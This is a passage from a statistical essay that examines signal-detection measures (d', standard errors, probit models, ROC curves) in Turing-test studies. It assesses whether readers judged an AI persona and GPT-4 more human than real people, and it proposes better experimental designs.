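corrected rate = (number of "human" verdicts + 0.5) ÷ (number of verdicts + 1)

They counted "AI" verdicts instead, but the correction works the same way. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus found in simulations that this correction always made d' too small, but was less biased than the usual alternative, which adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1.

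The correction can dominate the result when a judge has few verdicts. Nearly half of the participants in the 2023 experiment played only one game. A judge who met one AI, identified it correctly and met no people would get corrected rates of 75% for identifying AIs and 50% for mistaking people for AIs, which gives a d' of 0.67. This noise may explain why one of Jones and Bergen's findings weakened when they switched from accuracy to d'. Judges who knew more about language models had been significantly more accurate (p = 0.012), but no such relationship was significant with d' (all p > 0.1).

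Unequal numbers of transcripts can also inflate a student's d'. If a student answered "human" to all 25 human transcripts and all 5 Dragon transcripts, their corrected rates would be 98% and 92%, giving a d' of +0.69 even though they had made no distinction. Averaging the students' individual values could therefore hide a reversal.

### How much can 55 transcripts show?

GPT-4's verdicts are the easiest to check because it judged each transcript once. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* reports percentages for Dragon of 50.9% with the original judges and 70.9% with GPT-4, which match 28 and 39 transcripts out of 55. They also match 56 and 78 out of 110, but then Dragon would have supplied 44% of the AI transcripts, twice its share of the AI games in the full experiment.

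The standard error of a z value is

SE of z(p) = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) ÷ φ(z(p))

where n is the number of verdicts and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. GPT-4 passed 87 of the 250 people and 39 of the 55 Dragon witnesses, so

people: √(0.348 × 0.652 ÷ 250) ÷ 0.370 = 0.082

Dragon: √(0.709 × 0.291 ÷ 55) ÷ 0.343 = 0.179

SE of d' = √(0.082² + 0.179²) = 0.197

The 95% interval runs from about −1.33 to −0.56, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.94. GPT-4's reversal is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be anything from moderate to very large. More than four fifths of the estimate's variance comes from the Dragon transcripts, so adding human transcripts would hardly narrow the interval.

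The students gave about 5,450 verdicts, but about ten students read each transcript. If one Dragon conversation happened to be unusually convincing, it would have convinced most of its readers. The interval for the students' d' of −0.57 depends on how closely readers of the same transcript agreed:

| Agreement between readers of a transcript | 95% interval for d' |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | −0.69 to −0.44 |
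| Same as in the 2025 replication (kappa of 0.54) | −0.87 to −0.26 |
| Complete | −0.97 to −0.16 |

The reversal holds even in the last row. The estimate in the middle row is probably a little pessimistic, because some of the agreement in the replication came from readers recognising ELIZA rather than from differences between conversations with the same persona.

The published test of the difference between Dragon and people gives a z of 9.16. Treating all 5,450 verdicts as independent gives about 9, so the researchers' statistical model seems to have made little allowance for differences between transcripts. With the replication's level of agreement, z would be about 3.6, which is still strong evidence of a reversal but much weaker than the published figure suggests.

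Rathi and colleagues don't report how many of the replication's transcripts came from the TIKTOK persona. If a fifth of the AI games used it, the same calculation gives an interval of −0.69 to −0.08 around the replication's estimate of −0.38. That interval only just excludes zero, but the replication used new conversations and new readers, so its result makes it less likely that the first experiment's result was due to chance. The difference between the two estimates could also easily be due to chance.

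A better experiment would use more transcripts with fewer readers for each. The 2023 experiment produced 855 Dragon games and 793 games with human witnesses. If the students had spread their 5,450 verdicts across all of them, the margin of error would have been about ±0.11, compared with ±0.31 in the middle row.

### Did the choice of transcripts or readers favour Dragon?

Choosing Dragon for its results with interactive judges shouldn't have inflated its pass rate with the students. The researchers also preregistered the comparison between people and the best GPT-4 witness, so they didn't pick it after seeing the results.

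Balancing Dragon's transcripts by the original verdicts probably made little difference either. Dragon had passed 49.7% of the time, so an even split was close to what a typical random sample would contain. Still, a random sample of 55 could easily have had an original pass rate seven points higher or lower, and balancing kept the researchers from drawing an unusually convincing or unconvincing set by chance.

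More worryingly, the researchers removed transcripts with abusive, racist or disturbing language, to protect the readers. They don't say how many they removed or whether the language usually came from the judge or the witness. Jones and Bergen's judges sometimes took a refusal to swear or offend as a sign of an AI, so an abusive witness may have seemed especially human. If most of the abusive witnesses were people, removing them would have lowered the human pass rate and pushed d' toward a reversal. But only a large number of such removals could explain the students' 20-point gap.

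The students' background could also have favoured Dragon. The human witnesses in 2023 were website visitors, while Dragon played somebody young, casual and sassy, who may have sounded more like the students' own friends. If so, the reversal would be real for these readers but might not appear with others. The replication's human witnesses were students too, and the persona was still judged human more often than they were, so the witnesses' unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

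The two pass rates in the interactive comparison come from judges with different amounts of experience. In 2023, 709 of Dragon's 855 games were the judge's first, compared with 308 of the 793 games with people. Judges learned who the witness was after each game and became more accurate with practice. In first games alone, people passed 63% of the time and Dragon 51%, which lowers d' from 0.42 to 0.31. Judges could still tell Dragon from people, but the difference between these judges and the students who read the transcripts is a little smaller than it seemed.

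### Modelling each verdict separately

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with pooling by fitting a model to the individual verdicts. A probit model is a regression that uses Φ to turn a score into a probability. For judge i and transcript j, it would be

P("human") = Φ(b + d'X_j + u_i + w_j)

X_j is +½ if the witness is a person and −½ if it is an AI. The term u_i is how much more readily this judge answers "human" than the average judge, and w_j is how much more human this transcript seems than the average transcript of its kind. Both are random effects, which means they are assumed to follow bell curves whose widths are estimated.

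If all the judges and transcripts were alike, u and w would be zero, so z(H) would be b + d'/2 and z(F) would be b − d'/2. Their difference is d', so the coefficient of the witness's source is the sensitivity. Their average is b, which equals −c. When judges and transcripts vary, the model accounts for those differences separately from d'. It also needs no correction for rates of 0 or 1, because it estimates each judge's leaning partly from the other judges' responses.

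Morey et al. (2008) show that adding up confidence ratings over people or items distorts estimates of sensitivity and curve width, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. They recommend a model that estimates variation between people and between items together. Software for this has existed for years. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such models and supplies a function for the statistics program R, and *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial. Rathi and colleagues have put the replication's data, code and transcripts online, so other researchers could fit the model without a new experiment.

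The model's d' would not be directly comparable with the pooled values. It measures the gap in units of the variation that remains after removing differences between judges and between transcripts, so it is usually further from zero:

pooled d' = model's d' ÷ √(1 + (SD of u)² + (SD of w)²)

If the standard deviation of u were 0.8 and that of w were 1, a pooled d' of −0.57 would become −0.92 in the model, even though the students would be making no more mistakes.

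Extending the model to let d' differ between judges would show whether most students had people and Dragon the wrong way round or whether a minority with a very strong reversal produced the result.

Another extension would test whether people vary more than the persona. A general lean toward "human" could put the persona ahead only if they do. Several readers judged each transcript, so the model can use how much they agree to estimate the spread of w separately for people and for the persona. If the human witnesses vary enormously, some will seem human to nearly all readers and others to almost none, so readers will rarely disagree about them.

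For the first displaced test, the human curve would have to be 3.7 times as wide as Dragon's. Suppose that half of the variance in Dragon's curve comes from differences between the students, and that they differ by the same amount when judging people. Two students should then give the same verdict on about 91% of the human transcripts and 76% of Dragon's. If they agreed about equally often on both, the exception would be hard to defend. The published figures don't separate agreement about people from agreement about Dragon.

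### An ROC curve from the confidence ratings

The judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, which is enough to draw an ROC curve. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, explains how to combine a two-way verdict and a confidence rating into one scale. At a confidence of 80, an "AI" verdict becomes −80 and a "human" verdict becomes +80. The analyst then picks a cut-off, such as +60, and counts every transcript rated above it as a pass. The pass rates for people and Dragon at that cut-off give one point on the curve. Moving the cut-off from +100 down to −100 gives the other points, including the published pass rates, which use a cut-off of zero.

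The table compares two explanations of the students' verdicts on the 2023 transcripts. In one, Dragon seems more human than people do on average, and both vary equally. In the other, people and Dragon seem equally human on average, but people vary 3.7 times as much. Both explanations fit the published rates exactly, but their predictions at other cut-offs are very different.

| Dragon passing | People passing if Dragon seems more human | People passing if people vary more |
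|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 37% |
| 30% | 14% | 44% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 78% (published) | 58% | 58% |
| 95% | 86% | 67% |

In the middle column, Dragon is ahead at every cut-off, so the whole curve lies below the diagonal. In the last column, people are ahead when the cut-off is strict and Dragon is ahead when it is lax, so the curve crosses the diagonal. This difference is large enough that even a rough curve should show it. But a crossing near a corner wouldn't rule out a reversal. If people varied 1.3 times as much as Dragon, the curve would cross where about 5% of both pass, but Dragon would still seem more human on average. The area under the curve is therefore a better test than whether the curve crosses the diagonal, and an area clearly below 0.5 would confirm the reversal.

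Neither of the San Diego papers on displaced and inverted tests includes this curve. The first uses ROC curves only to choose cut-offs for its statistical detectors, and the judges' confidence only to check whether confident verdicts were more often right. They were among the original judges, but among the students accuracy fell slightly as confidence rose, as one would expect if the students were misreading the evidence. The students' "human" and "AI" verdicts were about equally likely to be right (49% and 48%), so the fall can't simply be due to greater confidence in one answer. But the relationship was weak, and it covers all the witnesses, not only Dragon.

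In the replication, by contrast, GPT-4o was more often right when it was more confident (p = 0.007), which fits its positive d' over all the AI witnesses. But its most confident verdicts may have been the ones on ELIZA, so this result doesn't show that it could tell people from the other AIs.

Ratings have drawbacks too, because one judge's 70 may be another's 95, and combining their ratings can distort the curve. Many psychologists have treated lopsided ROC curves in memory research as evidence about how memory works, but Pratte et al. (2010) propose that the lopsidedness may come from averaging over people and items. Maniscalco and Lau show in simulations that a curve can also look as if the widths differ when they don't, if a judge's confidence is a better guide to accuracy for one answer than for the other. A judge might, for example, know when an "AI" verdict is safe but have little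 idea when a "human" verdict is. Researchers would therefore need to confirm a crossing in the San Diego ratings by making judges change their criterion.

### Changing what judges expect and what they are paid

One way to do this is to tell some readers that most witnesses are AIs and others that most are people. Suppose readers who expected mostly AIs judged 41% of Dragon's transcripts to be human, down from 78%. If Dragon seems more human than people do on average, those readers should judge 21% of the people to be human. If people instead vary 3.7 times as much as Dragon in how human they seem, the figure should be 48%.

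Paying judges the same amount for every correct verdict would test whether politeness makes them lenient about slang.

| Why the persona is ahead | Readers expect mostly AIs | Readers are paid for correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| It seems more human | Both pass rates fall, persona still ahead | Little change |
| People vary more than it does | Both pass rates fall, people overtake it | Little change |
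| Judges are lenient about slang out of politeness | Both pass rates fall, persona still ahead | Persona's lead shrinks |
| Judges need less other evidence because they think slang is a sign of a person | Both pass rates fall, persona still ahead | Little change |

These experiments can't separate the first explanation from the last, and neither can forced choice or giving human witnesses the persona's style.

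The information about the witnesses would have to be persuasive, because people usually move their criteria too little. Experimenters would also need to keep the transcripts the same in every group. If the strict group really saw more AIs, the human witnesses might seem more or less human by comparison, as the real voices did when the AI voices around them changed. Experimenters could tell the groups different things about a large pool of transcripts but analyse only a set that every group read. Rewards make this easier, because experimenters can pay one group extra for catching AIs and another extra for recognising people without changing the transcripts.

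The 2023 experiment may already contain a rough version of the base-rate test. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games in which the judge probably expected an AI after a run of them. If enough of those games had human witnesses, their pass rates would show whether people did better relative to Dragon when judges were suspicious. This evidence would be weak, because these judges had also had more practice than most.
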